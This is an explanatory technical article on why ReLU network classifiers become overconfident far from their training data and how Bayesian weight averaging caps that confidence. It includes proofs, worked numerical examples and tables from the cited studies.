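# Overconfidence of ReLU networks far from their training data, and how Bayesian inference reduces it

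## ReLU classifiers, confidence and distributions over weights

A neural network classifier maps an input, such as a photograph or a row of medical measurements, to a probability for each class on a fixed list. Many such networks consist of linear layers and rectified linear units (ReLUs), and ordinary training produces a single set of weights for them. With a single set of weights, the probability of some class almost always approaches one as an input moves far away from the training data, although nothing in the data supports that certainty.

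Bayesian inference replaces the single set of weights with a probability distribution over many sets and averages their predictions. Far from the data, the averaged confidence usually levels off below one, at a value that depends on how widely the distribution spreads. Guaranteeing that it falls to an even split between the classes takes further assumptions or a different network.

### From scores to probabilities

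A ReLU is the function max(0, z), which passes a positive number on unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. A ReLU network alternates these units with linear layers, each of which multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds a vector of offsets. With one hidden layer the whole computation is

f(x) = W₂ max(0, W₁x + b₁) + b₂,

and deeper networks repeat the inner step. Convolutional layers, residual layers and the usual kinds of pooling fit the same scheme, as Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, point out. In every case the output is a piecewise affine function of the input. The input space splits into finitely many polytopes, the linear regions, and within any one of them f(x) is a fixed matrix times x plus a fixed vector.

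The numbers in f(x) are the logits, raw scores that can take any value. With two classes one logit is enough, and the sigmoid σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns it into the probability of class 1. A logit of 0 gives 0.5, a logit of 2 gives 0.88 and a logit of 6 gives 0.998. With K classes the network returns K logits, and the softmax exponentiates each one and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, so that the probabilities add up to one. Adding the same number to all the logits doesn't change the probabilities, so only the differences between logits matter.

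Training adjusts the weights, collected in a vector θ, to lower the cross-entropy. This is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct label, averaged over the training examples. An example adds 0.11 to the sum if its correct label gets probability 0.9, and 4.6 if it gets 0.01. The cross-entropy depends only on the network's outputs for the training examples, so it does not directly constrain the probabilities for other inputs. Most training also includes weight decay, a penalty proportional to the squared length of θ.

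The doctoral thesis *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) gives a probabilistic interpretation of this procedure. The summed cross-entropy is the negative log-probability of the observed labels given θ. The weight-decay penalty is, up to a constant, the negative log-density of a Gaussian centred on zero, which serves as a prior over the weights. Minimising their sum therefore finds the weight vector with the highest probability density given the data, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate.

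### Confidence and calibration

The confidence of a classifier at an input is the largest class probability it assigns there. For two classes, it equals σ(|f(x)|) and lies between 0.5 and 1. For K classes, its minimum is 1/K, the uniform confidence, which occurs when the classifier assigns every class the same probability.

Calibration is a property of a set of predictions. If a calibrated classifier gives a class probability 0.8 on many inputs, about 80% of those inputs belong to that class. Researchers check this by sorting test inputs into bins by predicted probability and counting how many in each bin belong to the class. The test inputs normally come from the same source as the training data, so a good calibration score is weak evidence that the classifier is calibrated on inputs from elsewhere.

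Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, showed that a classifier can be reasonably well calibrated near its training data without becoming less certain far from it. They drew points in the plane from two overlapping classes with known probabilities and trained six methods on them, four based on ReLU networks and two on nonparametric Bayesian models. All six were reasonably well calibrated where data were plentiful, out to a radius of about 30 in one dataset and 20 in another. At radii of 80 to 120 and of 700 to 1,000, the ReLU-based methods were no less certain than near the data, and three of the four had uncertainty close to zero. The two nonparametric models did become less certain. Grefsrud and colleagues stress that their evidence is limited to three synthetic datasets.

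In the tail of the second dataset, the networks' predictions nearly matched the true class frequencies. Confidence far from the training data can therefore turn out to be correct; the objection is that the training data gave no grounds for it.

A calculation in the same paper shows why calibration and caution can conflict. Suppose a region holds N training points, s of them in class 1. With a symmetric prior of strength α, a Bayesian estimate of the probability of class 1 is (s + α)/(N + 2α). Setting α = 0 gives the observed frequency, which is unbiased, but the estimate is then 1 if the region's only point is in class 1. Setting α = 1 gives 2/3 in that case and 1/2 in an empty region. With a thousand points, the choice of α hardly matters. When data are scarce, some bias towards 1/2 is desirable, even though the estimate is then not strictly calibrated.

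The rest of the literature builds on the principle that a classifier should have low confidence far from its training data. Hein and colleagues regard this as a minimal requirement for any classifier. In driving or medical diagnosis, a system can pass low-confidence cases on to a second sensor or a doctor. The thesis gives the example of a network trained to tell cats from dogs, which returns some value even for a picture of a pizza. Because the network has only two classes, it can express doubt only by splitting the probability evenly between them.

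### What counts as far

Hein and colleagues multiply an input x by a scale factor δ and let δ grow without limit, so that the point δx moves away from the origin in a straight line. Because a finite training set fits inside some ball, the point eventually moves beyond all the data in any direction. After crossing finitely many region boundaries, it also stays inside one unbounded linear region, the outer region for that direction, where the network is a single affine function. The asymptotic confidence is the limit of the confidence along this path. This definition makes it possible to study confidence far from the data without a model of the data.

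Hein and colleagues concede that their theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, and a scaled image soon goes outside that range. The theorem also does not cover inputs that are unlike the training data without being far from the origin. Such an input may lie in a gap between two clusters of training data, or it may be an image whose pixels are all within range but which as a whole resembles nothing in the training set.

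Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, produced many such images with an evolutionary algorithm. It mutates images at random and keeps, for each class, the image to which the network assigns the highest probability of belonging to that class. They first tested LeNet, a small ReLU network trained on the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset. Within 200 generations, its median confidence reached 99.99% on images that looked like static. AlexNet, trained on 1.3 million photographs in the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 generations its median confidence was only 21.59%, although images for 45 classes reached at least 99%. Regular patterns worked much better, reaching a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations.

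Their leading explanation is that a classifier gives high confidence to any image that lies within a class's region and far from its boundaries, whether or not the image looks like the class. The classifier has to assign every point in its input space to some class, so a region can be vastly larger than the part its training examples occupy. This is similar to the argument about δx. However, the images came from a deliberate search for high confidence, so the experiment proves that such inputs exist within the pixel range but gives little idea of how often one would occur without a search.

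### Averaging over weights

Many weight vectors fit a finite training set about equally well, but MAP training keeps only one. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) attributes part of the overconfidence of ordinary networks to this, because limited data leave the trained vector some distance from the ideal one, and a single vector does not indicate how large that distance is.

Bayesian inference keeps the record. It begins with a prior p(θ), a distribution over weight vectors before any data, and multiplies it by the probability p(D | θ) that each vector gives to the training labels D. Dividing by a constant p(D), so that the total is one, yields the posterior:

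p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / p(D).

A prediction then uses every weight vector in proportion to its posterior probability. For two classes the predictive distribution is

p(y = 1 | x, D) = ∫ σ(f(x; θ)) p(θ | D) dθ,

where f(x; θ) is the logit at input x under weights θ. For more classes the softmax takes the place of the sigmoid.

Averaging predictions over a posterior lowers extreme confidence only to the extent that plausible weight vectors disagree about the class. For example, a posterior might contain only two weight vectors, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. At an input near the training data, their logits might be 3 and 2.5, which give probabilities of 0.95 and 0.92 and a weighted average of 0.94. Far from the data, the logits might be 60 and −45. Each network is then almost certain, but of opposite classes, and the average is 0.70. If both logits had been large and positive, the average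 would have been almost 1.

The integral combines uncertainty about the weights, called epistemic, with noise in the labels, called aleatoric. Suppose that at one input the classes overlap and every plausible weight vector gives a probability of 0.5, while at another input half of the posterior gives 0.99 and the other half 0.01. The predictive probability is 0.5 in both cases, so confidence alone cannot distinguish them. More training data would settle the disagreement at the second input, but no amount would help at the first, where the labels themselves are noisy. Grefsrud and colleagues measure uncertainty by the standard deviation of the class probability across weight vectors, which is 0 at the first input and 0.49 at the second.

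For a neural network, nobody can evaluate the integral exactly, because the logit depends on the weights in a complicated, nonlinear way and the constant p(D) is itself an integral over all of them. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) notes that even a linear classifier with Gaussian weights has in general no closed formula for the averaged sigmoid. Monte Carlo averaging approximates the integral by drawing weight vectors at random and taking the mean of their predictions. Kristiadi and colleagues use 100 draws for some of their experiments. But drawing from the true posterior is also hard, so most methods substitute a simpler distribution, often a Gaussian.

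Even the Gaussian is hard to compute with. For a network with a million weights, its covariance matrix has about half a trillion distinct entries, so practical methods keep only part of it. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* notes that richer distributions generally require more computing resources, while overly simple ones bring little or no advantage over a single weight vector.

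### Three measures of overconfidence

Researchers usually train a classifier on one dataset and then test it on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which come from another source. They often report the same three metrics.

Mean maximum confidence (MMC) is the average confidence over a set of inputs. Three OOD inputs with confidences of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 have an MMC of 0.7. Lower is better on OOD inputs. However, a classifier that always assigned probability 1/K to every class would have the lowest possible MMC and be useless, so papers also report the MMC on familiar test data.

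The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) measures how well confidence separates in-distribution inputs from OOD inputs. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen in-distribution input has higher confidence than a randomly chosen OOD input, with ties counting half. If two in-distribution inputs have confidences of 0.95 and 0.80 and two OOD inputs have 0.90 and 0.60, the in-distribution input has higher confidence in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and a value near zero means that OOD inputs almost always have higher confidence.

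FPR@95 is the false positive rate when the confidence threshold is set so that 95% of in-distribution inputs pass. A false positive is an OOD input that also passes. If 19 of 20 in-distribution inputs and 4 of 10 OOD inputs have a confidence of at least 0.70, the FPR@95 is 0.40.

The same network can score well on one measure and badly on another. Hein and colleagues trained a network in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and tested it on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The MMC was 0.949 on CIFAR-10 and 0.800 on SVHN. The AUROC was 0.850, but the FPR@95 was 0.783, meaning that a threshold that accepted 95% of the CIFAR-10 photographs also accepted 78% of the house numbers. Their MNIST network had an MMC of 0.654 on pictures of clothing, where uniform confidence would be 0.1, but its AUROC was 0.972. AUROC depends only on the order of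 the confidences, so a network can separate two sources well while being far too confident on both.

### Origins of the problem

The Bayesian remedy predates the study of overconfidence in ReLU networks. MacKay (1992), in *The evidence framework applied to classification networks*, argued that a classifier's output should be averaged over the posterior. He proposed a simple approximation to this average, which "moderates" the output of the most probable weight vector, and reported that it improved performance. Kristiadi and colleagues also credit him with showing by experiment that the uncertainty of Bayesian networks is high in regions without training data. The experiments covered particular examples and did not prove this for ReLU networks in general.

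The fooling images of Nguyen and colleagues (2015) made overconfidence on strange inputs widely known. They also tried a crude form of averaging, over three networks with different architectures, but evolutionary search still found images with a mean confidence of 90% or more for 231 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Hein and colleagues (2019) proved that the confidence of a ReLU network tends to one along almost every path δx as δ grows. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) cautions that this theorem is about ReLU and that readers often overstate its scope.

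Kristiadi and colleagues combined the two lines of work in 2020. For two classes and a Gaussian distribution over the weights, they used an approximation like MacKay's to derive an upper bound below one on the confidence in the limit far from the training data. The Gaussian need not come from Bayes' rule, and it can cover only the last layer's weights.

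## Why a single trained ReLU network becomes certain far from the data

Far enough from the training data, each logit of a ReLU network follows a straight line as the scale factor δ grows. If two logits have different slopes, the gap between them grows without limit, and the softmax turns a large gap into near-certainty. The proof shows that the logits do become straight lines and that their slopes almost always differ.

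### The network as one matrix and one vector

At a given x, a diagonal matrix S can stand in for a whole layer of ReLUs. It has a 1 for each unit that is on, meaning that the unit's input is positive, and a 0 for each unit that is off. A network with one hidden layer becomes

f(x) = W₂S₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂S₁W₁)x + (W₂S₁b₁ + b₂).

The first bracket is a matrix V and the second is a vector a, so f(x) = Vx + a. With two hidden layers,

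V = W₃S₂W₂S₁W₁ and a = W₃S₂W₂S₁b₁ + W₃S₂b₂ + b₃,

and every further layer adds one weight matrix and one on/off matrix to the product. The same form covers the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small slope instead of replacing them with zero. The slope then takes the place of the 0 on the diagonal.

V has one row for each class and one column for each input feature. Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, point out that V is the matrix of the network's derivatives. The entry in row k and column d is the rate at which the logit of class k changes as feature d increases.

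V and a depend on x only through which hidden units are on and which are off. A network with N hidden units has at most 2ᴺ of these on/off patterns, so it has finitely many pairs (V, a). The inputs that share a pattern make up one linear region.

Each hidden unit contributes one condition to the definition of a linear region, either that the unit's input is positive or that it is not. In the first layer, this condition is a linear inequality in x. It is also linear in every later layer, because once the activation patterns of the earlier layers are fixed, the unit's input is an affine function of x. A linear region is therefore an intersection of N half-spaces, which makes it convex, meaning that the line segment between any two of its points lies inside it.

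A network with one input, two hidden units and one logit is small enough to follow by hand:

f(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) − 1.

When x is positive, only the unit ReLU(x) is on, and f(x) = 2x − 1. When x is negative, only ReLU(−x) is on, and f(x) = x − 1. The network has two linear regions, with V = 2 on the right and V = 1 on the left, and both regions extend to infinity.

### Why δx stays in one outer region

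Hein and colleagues prove that the ray traced by δx as δ grows changes region only finitely often. Each region is convex, so it contains the whole segment between any two of its points, and the ray cannot re-enter a region it has left. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray eventually enters a last one, the outer region, and stays there.

For a network with one hidden layer, we can easily calculate where the outer region begins. The input to a hidden unit with weights w and offset b is δ(w·x) + b, which changes sign at most once as δ increases from zero, at δ = −b/(w·x). The largest of these values across the units is where the ray last enters a new region. It can be very large if w·x is close to zero for some unit, and the lemma gives no general limit on it. In a network of any depth without offsets, no unit switches along the ray, so f(δx) = δf(x) for every positive δ, and x is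 already in its outer region.

### The theorem and its proof

Hein and colleagues (2019) proved that, as long as V has no two identical rows in any linear region, almost every input x has a class whose probability at δx tends to 1 as δ goes to infinity. The exceptional inputs have zero volume in the input space.

To prove it, take δ large enough for δx to be in its outer region. Write vₖ for row k of that region's V, and aₖ for entry k of its a. The logit of class k is then

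fₖ(δx) = δ(vₖ·x) + aₖ,

a straight line in δ with slope vₖ·x. Suppose that one class, k*, has a larger slope than all the others. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by the exponential of this class's logit gives its probability as

1 / (1 + Σ exp(−δgₗ + aₗ − aₖ*)), where gₗ = (vₖ* − vₗ)·x

and the sum runs over the other classes l. Every gₗ is positive, so every exponent goes to minus infinity, every term of the sum goes to zero and the probability goes to 1. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020) describes the limit as a "one-hot vector", with a 1 for one class and 0 for the rest.

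It remains to show that ties for the largest slope are rare. Classes k and l have equal slopes when (vₖ − vₗ)·x = 0. Because the two rows differ, this equation defines a hyperplane through the origin, which has zero volume. There are finitely many pairs of classes and finitely many regions, so the hyperplanes together also have zero volume.

The formula also implies that one minus the confidence shrinks roughly in proportion to exp(−δg), where g is the smallest of the gₗ, so confidence approaches one exponentially with distance. The δ needed to reach a given confidence is roughly inversely proportional to g, so it is large for inputs whose two steepest logits have nearly the same slope.

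In the one-dimensional network, the logit at x = 1 is f(1) = 1, so the confidence is σ(1) = 0.73. At x = 5 the logit is 9 and the confidence is 0.9999. At x = −5 the logit is −6, so the network assigns class 0 a probability of 0.9975. Confidence approaches one more slowly on the left because the slope is 1 there and 2 on the right.

Confidence does not always rise steadily as an input moves away from the origin, and the predicted class can change. At x = 0.25 the logit is −0.5, so the network predicts class 0 with confidence 0.62. Doubling this input gives x = 0.5, which is on the decision boundary, so the confidence falls to 0.5. Multiplying the original input by 20 gives x = 5, where the network predicts class 1 with confidence close to 1. The class changes because the offset a determines the sign of the logit near the origin, but the slope term grows with x and eventually outweighs it.

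The proof holds for random weights as well as trained ones, and for any number of training examples. *Exactness at Inference* illustrates the effect of more data by fitting networks with twelve hidden units to the curve x², using between 5 and 150 evenly spaced points. A network of that size can bend at most twelve times, and the number of bends in use rose only from 10 to 12 while the error fell from 0.399 to 0.052. Most of the improvement came from better placement of the bends within the range of the data. Beyond the outermost bend, such a network continues in a straight line, regardless of the curve's shape there.

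Hein and colleagues conclude that only changing the architecture can remove the problem. They contrast ReLU networks with radial basis function networks, whose predictions approach a uniform distribution over the classes far from the data.

### Flat regions and ties

The theorem allows two kinds of exception. In one, the logits stop growing. Removing the second unit from the example gives f(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 1, which is −1 for every negative x. The confidence is therefore 0.73 at both x = −5 and x = −5 million. If we write this network with two logits, f(x) and 0, its V has two rows of zeros for negative x, which violates the condition about identical rows. These exceptions make up half of all inputs, so their volume is not zero.

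Hein and colleagues consider such a violation hardly imaginable in a normally trained network, unless the output is constant. They add that it would affect only points in that region, and that nobody knows how to enforce it during training. At least one trained network is a counterexample. In *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) followed several CIFAR-10 classifiers outwards along 100 directions given by noise images. Confidence generally converged to its maximum, but it stayed low for GOOD, a method that trains a network to minimise an upper bound on its confidence around OOD images. In the outer regions they examined, every unit in GOOD's last hidden layer received a negative input and was therefore off, so the logits equalled the final offsets and did not depend on x. GOOD is weak evidence that normal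 training would produce flat regions, because its training was far from ordinary and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 91%.

In the other kind of exception, two or more classes tie for the largest slope. Their logits then differ by a constant, which is the difference between their offsets. If two classes tie and their offsets differ by 1, the confidence tends to σ(1) ≈ 0.73, and the other classes' probabilities go to zero. If the two offsets are equal, the confidence tends to 0.5. A tie between classes with smaller slopes doesn't affect the limit. The theorem's condition is therefore stricter than the proof needs, because it rules out two identical rows even when a third class always has a larger slope.

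Exact ties between classes have zero volume, but near-ties are visible on a plot. If a two-class network's logit in some outer region is v·x + a, its confidence there is below 0.95 where the logit lies between −2.94 and 2.94. These points form a strip of width 5.9/‖v‖ around the decision boundary. The strip has the same width at any distance, so it covers a shrinking share of directions farther out.

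Ulmer and Cinà's plots fit this description. They trained a classifier on two interlocking half-moons of points and mapped its uncertainty over the plane. Its confidence was high and constant across large, open-ended areas. Small changes in the input still affected the confidence only in bands that followed the decision boundaries away from the data.

### Moving only some of the inputs

Data rarely change by having every feature multiplied by the same number. In a hospital, one measurement may take an extreme value while the rest remain normal. Ulmer and Cinà proved that overconfidence also occurs when a single feature grows. The same argument about regions applies, because a line parallel to an axis also cannot re-enter a convex region. The slope of class k along this line is the entry of V in row k and the column of the growing feature. If that column has no duplicate entries and V has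 no zeros, the probability of one class tends to 1.

*Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (Hoffmann and Klein, 2026) extends the result to any group of features. In its application, the inputs are a compressed brain scan and a date, and the classes are stages of the disease. If a patient's record covers 2005 to 2008 and a doctor wants a prediction for a scan made in 2025, the date is 17 years past the end of the record, but the scan is still ordinary.

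Their proof is short. If s stands for the scan and t for the date, the first layer computes

Wₜ(δt) + (Wₛs + b).

The bracket does not contain δ, so one can treat it as a new offset. This leaves a ReLU network whose only input is the date, and the original theorem applies to it.

This step requires the rows of V to differ in the columns of the features that grow. Hoffmann and Klein assume only that the full rows differ, which is not quite enough. A network that ignored the date would have a zero for every class in the date column, so its confidence would be the same in 2025 as in 2008, even if its rows differed in the scan columns. Ulmer and Cinà's condition on the column rules this case out. They also checked how often the part of their assumption about zeros fails. In one plot, about 6.3% of the points had a V with at least one zero entry, all in a single region.

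The limit matters more in practice if confidence approaches it at realistic distances from the data. Hoffmann and Klein report that this already happens a few years beyond a patient's recorded history, on both simulated and real data. Their two later test sets of real patients had only 92 and 11 observations.

### Smooth units and layer normalisation

Many recent networks use the GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU. Its output is close to z when z is large and positive, and close to zero when z is large and negative. A GELU network is not piecewise affine, so the proof does not cover it, and Ulmer and Cinà left the question open. *Exactness at Inference* reports a GELU network whose output diverged on both sides, although a single GELU grows on only one. The one-dimensional example suggests that this happens because a network normally contains units with positive input weights and units with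 negative ones, so some are active on each side. This result comes from a single network fitted to a curve and does not prove anything about classifiers.

Layer normalisation changes the behaviour more deeply. It subtracts the layer's mean from each number in a layer, then divides by the layer's standard deviation. Far from the origin, the numbers and their standard deviation both grow in proportion to δ, so the growth cancels. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) studies infinitely wide networks trained to convergence with a squared-error loss. It proves that one such layer anywhere in the network keeps the output, averaged over random starting weights, bounded over the whole input space. Without it, some training sets lead to unbounded outputs. The paper also reports experiments on small ReLU networks, with two layers of 128 units, trained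 on three one-dimensional curves. Beyond the data, the plain networks continued in a straight line, while those with layer normalisation levelled off.

The guarantee depends on how training selects the weights. Ziomek and colleagues also proved that no single bound holds for all the weight vectors that minimise the training loss, even with layer normalisation. Bounded logits can still be large. If two logits level off 10 apart, the confidence levels off at 0.99995, which is as misleading in practice as a limit of exactly one.

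### Why temperatures and rejection thresholds do not help

Temperature scaling divides all the logits by a number T before the softmax. Practitioners usually choose T to improve calibration on held-out data from the same source as the training data. In the formula for the probability of class k*, each exponent becomes (−δgₗ + aₗ − aₖ*)/T. This still goes to minus infinity for any fixed T, so the probability still tends to 1. With T above 1, the network reaches the same confidence at inputs roughly T times as far away.

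Setting T = 10 lowers the one-dimensional network's confidence at x = 5 from 0.9999 to 0.71. But at x = 50 the logit before scaling is 99, so the confidence is still above 0.9999. The same temperature lowers the confidence at x = 1 from 0.73 to 0.52, which removes most of the useful information near the origin. With two classes, temperature scaling also cannot separate familiar inputs from distant ones any better. The confidence is σ(|f(x)|/T), which ranks inputs in the same order for every T, so the AUROC does not change.

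Kristiadi and colleagues plotted the confidence of a classifier on a two-class toy dataset after choosing the best temperature in the usual way, and it remained overconfident far from the data. The argument depends on using the same T everywhere, because a divisor that grew in proportion to δ would keep the logits bounded.

A reject option fails for a similar reason. Suppose a system accepts a prediction only if its confidence is at least 0.95. Confidence at δx tends to 1 as δ grows, so along almost every ray it eventually exceeds this threshold, or any other threshold below 1. In the one-dimensional network, it does so for every x above 1.97 or below −1.94. If all the training data lay between −1.9 and 1.9, the system would reject every input in that range and accept every input far from it.

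Other scores based on the class probabilities have the same weakness. Entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the classes, goes to zero as the confidence goes to one. Ulmer and Cinà proved that entropy and several related scores converge to fixed values as a feature grows, so they stop reflecting distance from the data.

Hein and colleagues claim more broadly that no technique operating on the classifier's output can identify these inputs. This holds for rules that accept an input when its confidence is high, but the raw logits still contain some information. Along almost every ray, the gap between the largest logit and the others grows without limit, so a rule that rejected unusually large gaps would eventually reject δx. The theorem does not exclude such a rule, but it also does not show how well the rule would work at moderate distances, where the gaps may be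 no larger than usual.

### How far real networks have to go

Hein and colleagues measured the distance for image classifiers trained in the usual way. They used a LeNet for MNIST and residual networks for SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 classes). They trained every network with weight decay, which by itself reduces overconfidence.

They generated 10,000 images of uniform random noise. For each image, they searched for the smallest factor δ ≥ 1 such that the classifier's confidence in some class reached 99.9% when the image was multiplied by δ, and they took the median δ. In a second test, they clipped each scaled image to the valid pixel range, 0 to 1, and counted how often the confidence was still above 95%.

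| Training set | Test error | Median factor for 99.9% confidence | Share above 95% confidence after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.51% | 1.5 | 98.7% |
| SVHN | 3.53% | 28.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.87% | 8.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 31.97% | 9.9 | 99.8% |

The scaling factors are specific to the 2019 networks tested, but the distances are modest. On MNIST, multiplying a noise image's pixel values by 1.5 was typically enough to produce 99.9% confidence. The CIFAR-100 network had a mean confidence of only 0.751 on its test photographs and misclassified almost a third of them, yet it reached 99.9% on noise whose pixel values had been multiplied by about ten. Even the networks trained to have low confidence on noise became certain when the factor was large enough.

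The theorem does not apply to clipped images, because they no longer lie on the ray. At a factor of 8.1, clipping sets every pixel value that was originally above 0.12 to 1, so about 88% of the values are at their maximum and the picture is mostly white. The share is about 96% at a factor of 28.1, but only a third at MNIST's factor of 1.5.

Unscaled noise produced less extreme confidence. On smoother noise images within the valid range, the networks' mean maximum confidence was 0.463 for MNIST, 0.614 for CIFAR-100, 0.720 for SVHN and 0.825 for CIFAR-10. The comparison is rough because the two kinds of noise differ, but it suggests that brightening and clipping raised confidence well above the networks' level on noise in general, without searching over individual pixels.

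## How posterior variance grows with distance and where confidence settles

With a single weight vector, the logit of a two-class ReLU network at δx eventually follows a straight line in δ with a fixed slope. A distribution over the weights makes that slope uncertain. Suppose the slope s is Gaussian with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and the logit at δx is exactly sδ. As δ grows, most networks drawn from this distribution give class 1 a probability approaching one, but about 2.3% have a negative slope and give it a probability approaching zero. Increasing δ magnifies positive and negative logits alike, so the networks continue to disagree and their averaged confidence levels off below one.

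### Linear mean, quadratic variance

In this example, the logit has mean 2δ and variance δ². At δ = 10, its mean is 20 and its standard deviation is 10. Real networks follow the same pattern once δx is in its outer region.

The simplest case has uncertainty only in the last layer. Its weights w have a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, while the earlier layers are fixed and turn the input into a vector of hidden features h(x). The logit is w·h(x). The earlier layers form a ReLU network themselves, so in the outer region h(δx) = δr + q. The vector r contains the rate at which each feature grows, and q contains what is left over from the offsets. A weighted sum of jointly Gaussian numbers is Gaussian, so the logit is Gaussian too, with

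mean m = δ(μ·r) + μ·q,

variance v = δ² rᵀΣr + 2δ rᵀΣq + qᵀΣq.

When δ is large, the first term of each expression outweighs the rest. The mean then grows like δ and the variance like δ², so the standard deviation grows at the same rate as the mean. The ratio of the mean to the standard deviation approaches the mean of the slope divided by the slope's standard deviation.

If all the layers are uncertain, the logit contains products of uncertain weights, so it is no longer Gaussian. The usual approach is to linearise the network in its weights, replacing f(x; θ) with f(x; μ) + d(x)·(θ − μ), where d(x) is the gradient of the logit with respect to the weights, evaluated at their mean μ. The linearised logit is Gaussian, with mean f(x; μ) and variance dᵀΣd.

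The variance's growth rate depends on d. With one hidden layer, the logit is the sum of wⱼ max(0, aⱼ·x + bⱼ) over the hidden units, plus an offset c. For a unit that is on at δx, the derivative with respect to wⱼ is the unit's output, which grows linearly with δ. The derivative with respect to aⱼ is wⱼδx, which also grows linearly. The derivatives with respect to bⱼ and c are wⱼ and 1, which don't grow. For a unit that is off, the derivatives with respect to wⱼ, aⱼ and bⱼ are all zero.

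Kristiadi and colleagues show that the all-layer variance dᵀΣd is also quadratic in δ, however many layers the network has. In the outer region, the logit is δ(u·x) + c, where the vector u and the number c depend on the weights. Their proof uses the logit's derivative with respect to any weight θᵢ, which is δ(∂u/∂θᵢ·x) + ∂c/∂θᵢ and therefore at most linear in δ.

In a network without offsets, the variance of the logit grows quadratically whether or not the network is linearised, because f(δx; θ) = δf(x; θ) for every weight vector. Multiplying the input by δ therefore multiplies the mean of the logit by δ and its variance by δ². This holds exactly for any distribution over the weights under which the logit has a finite variance.

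### The probit approximation

The class probability is the average of the sigmoid σ(a) over a Gaussian logit a with mean m and variance v. This average has no closed-form expression, but it would have one if we replaced σ with Φ, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z. Like the sigmoid, Φ rises from 0 to 1 in an S shape and equals 0.5 at zero.

The first of the derivation's three steps approximates the sigmoid σ(a) by Φ(λa), where Φ is the standard normal CDF and λ is chosen so that the two curves have the same slope at zero. Their slopes there are 1/4 and λ/√(2π), so λ = √(π/8) ≈ 0.627.

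The second step averages Φ(λa) exactly. Φ(λa) is the probability that an independent standard Gaussian Z is at most λa. Its average over a is the probability that Z − λa is at most zero. This difference is Gaussian with mean −λm and variance 1 + λ²v, so the average is Φ(λm/√(1 + λ²v)).

The third step uses the match in the other direction, replacing Φ(λz) with σ(z). The result is

p(y = 1 | x, D) ≈ σ(z), with z = m / √(1 + πv/8).

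The formula goes back to Spiegelhalter and Lauritzen (1990) and to MacKay's work on moderated outputs (1992). With no uncertainty, v is zero and the formula returns σ(m), the MAP probability. A larger v moves z closer to zero.

For the running example, m = 2δ and v = δ². At δ = 1, z = 2/√1.393 = 1.69 and the Bayesian confidence is 0.845, compared with 0.881 for the MAP estimate. At δ = 10, the MAP logit is 20 and its confidence is practically 1, whereas z = 20/√40.3 = 3.15 and the Bayesian confidence is 0.959. As δ increases further, the 1 under the square root becomes negligible and δ cancels, so z tends to 2/√(π/8) = 3.19 and the confidence settles at 0.960.

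In general, as distance grows, z tends to the absolute value of the slope's mean divided by the product of √(π/8) and the slope's standard deviation. At large distances, the formula acts like temperature scaling with a temperature that grows in proportion to distance.

### The exact limit

As δ grows, the sigmoid of sδ tends to 1 if the slope s is positive and to 0 if s is negative. Its true average over the posterior, which is the predictive probability of class 1, therefore tends to the posterior probability that s is positive.

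An identity in *Semi-analytical approximations to statistical moments of sigmoid and softmax mappings* (Daunizeau, 2017) makes the argument precise. The sigmoid σ(a) is the probability that a + ε is positive, where ε is logistic noise. If the logit is sδ + c, the averaged sigmoid is therefore the probability that sδ + c + ε is positive. Dividing by δ doesn't change the sign, so this is also the probability that s + (c + ε)/δ is positive. The second term vanishes as δ grows, so the averaged sigmoid approaches the probability that s > 0.

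For a Gaussian slope, the asymptotic confidence is therefore

Φ(|mean of the slope| / standard deviation of the slope).

In the running example this is Φ(2) = 0.977. The argument also holds for a non-Gaussian slope, provided the slope is almost never exactly zero. It explains why the posterior with two weight vectors gave an average of 0.70 far from the data, where only the signs of the logits matter.

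The limiting confidence is 0.5 only if positive and negative slopes are equally probable, which for a Gaussian means a mean slope of zero. Outside flat regions, the mean slope is zero only on a set of inputs with zero volume. A limit of 0.5 in nearly every direction would require the variance to grow faster than δ², as it does with infinitely many ReLU features.

Raising the standard deviation of the slope to 4 makes the effect much stronger. About 31% of the plausible networks now have a negative slope.

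| Scale factor | MAP confidence | sd 1, probit | sd 1, exact | sd 4, probit | sd 4, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.845 | 0.845 | 0.677 | 0.676 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.959 | 0.975 | 0.689 | 0.691 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.960 | 0.977 | 0.690 | 0.691 |

With the wider distribution, confidence at δ = 1 is already close to its limit, but much lower than the MAP confidence at the same point. A Gaussian broad enough to lower a classifier's confidence far from the data can also lower it near the data.

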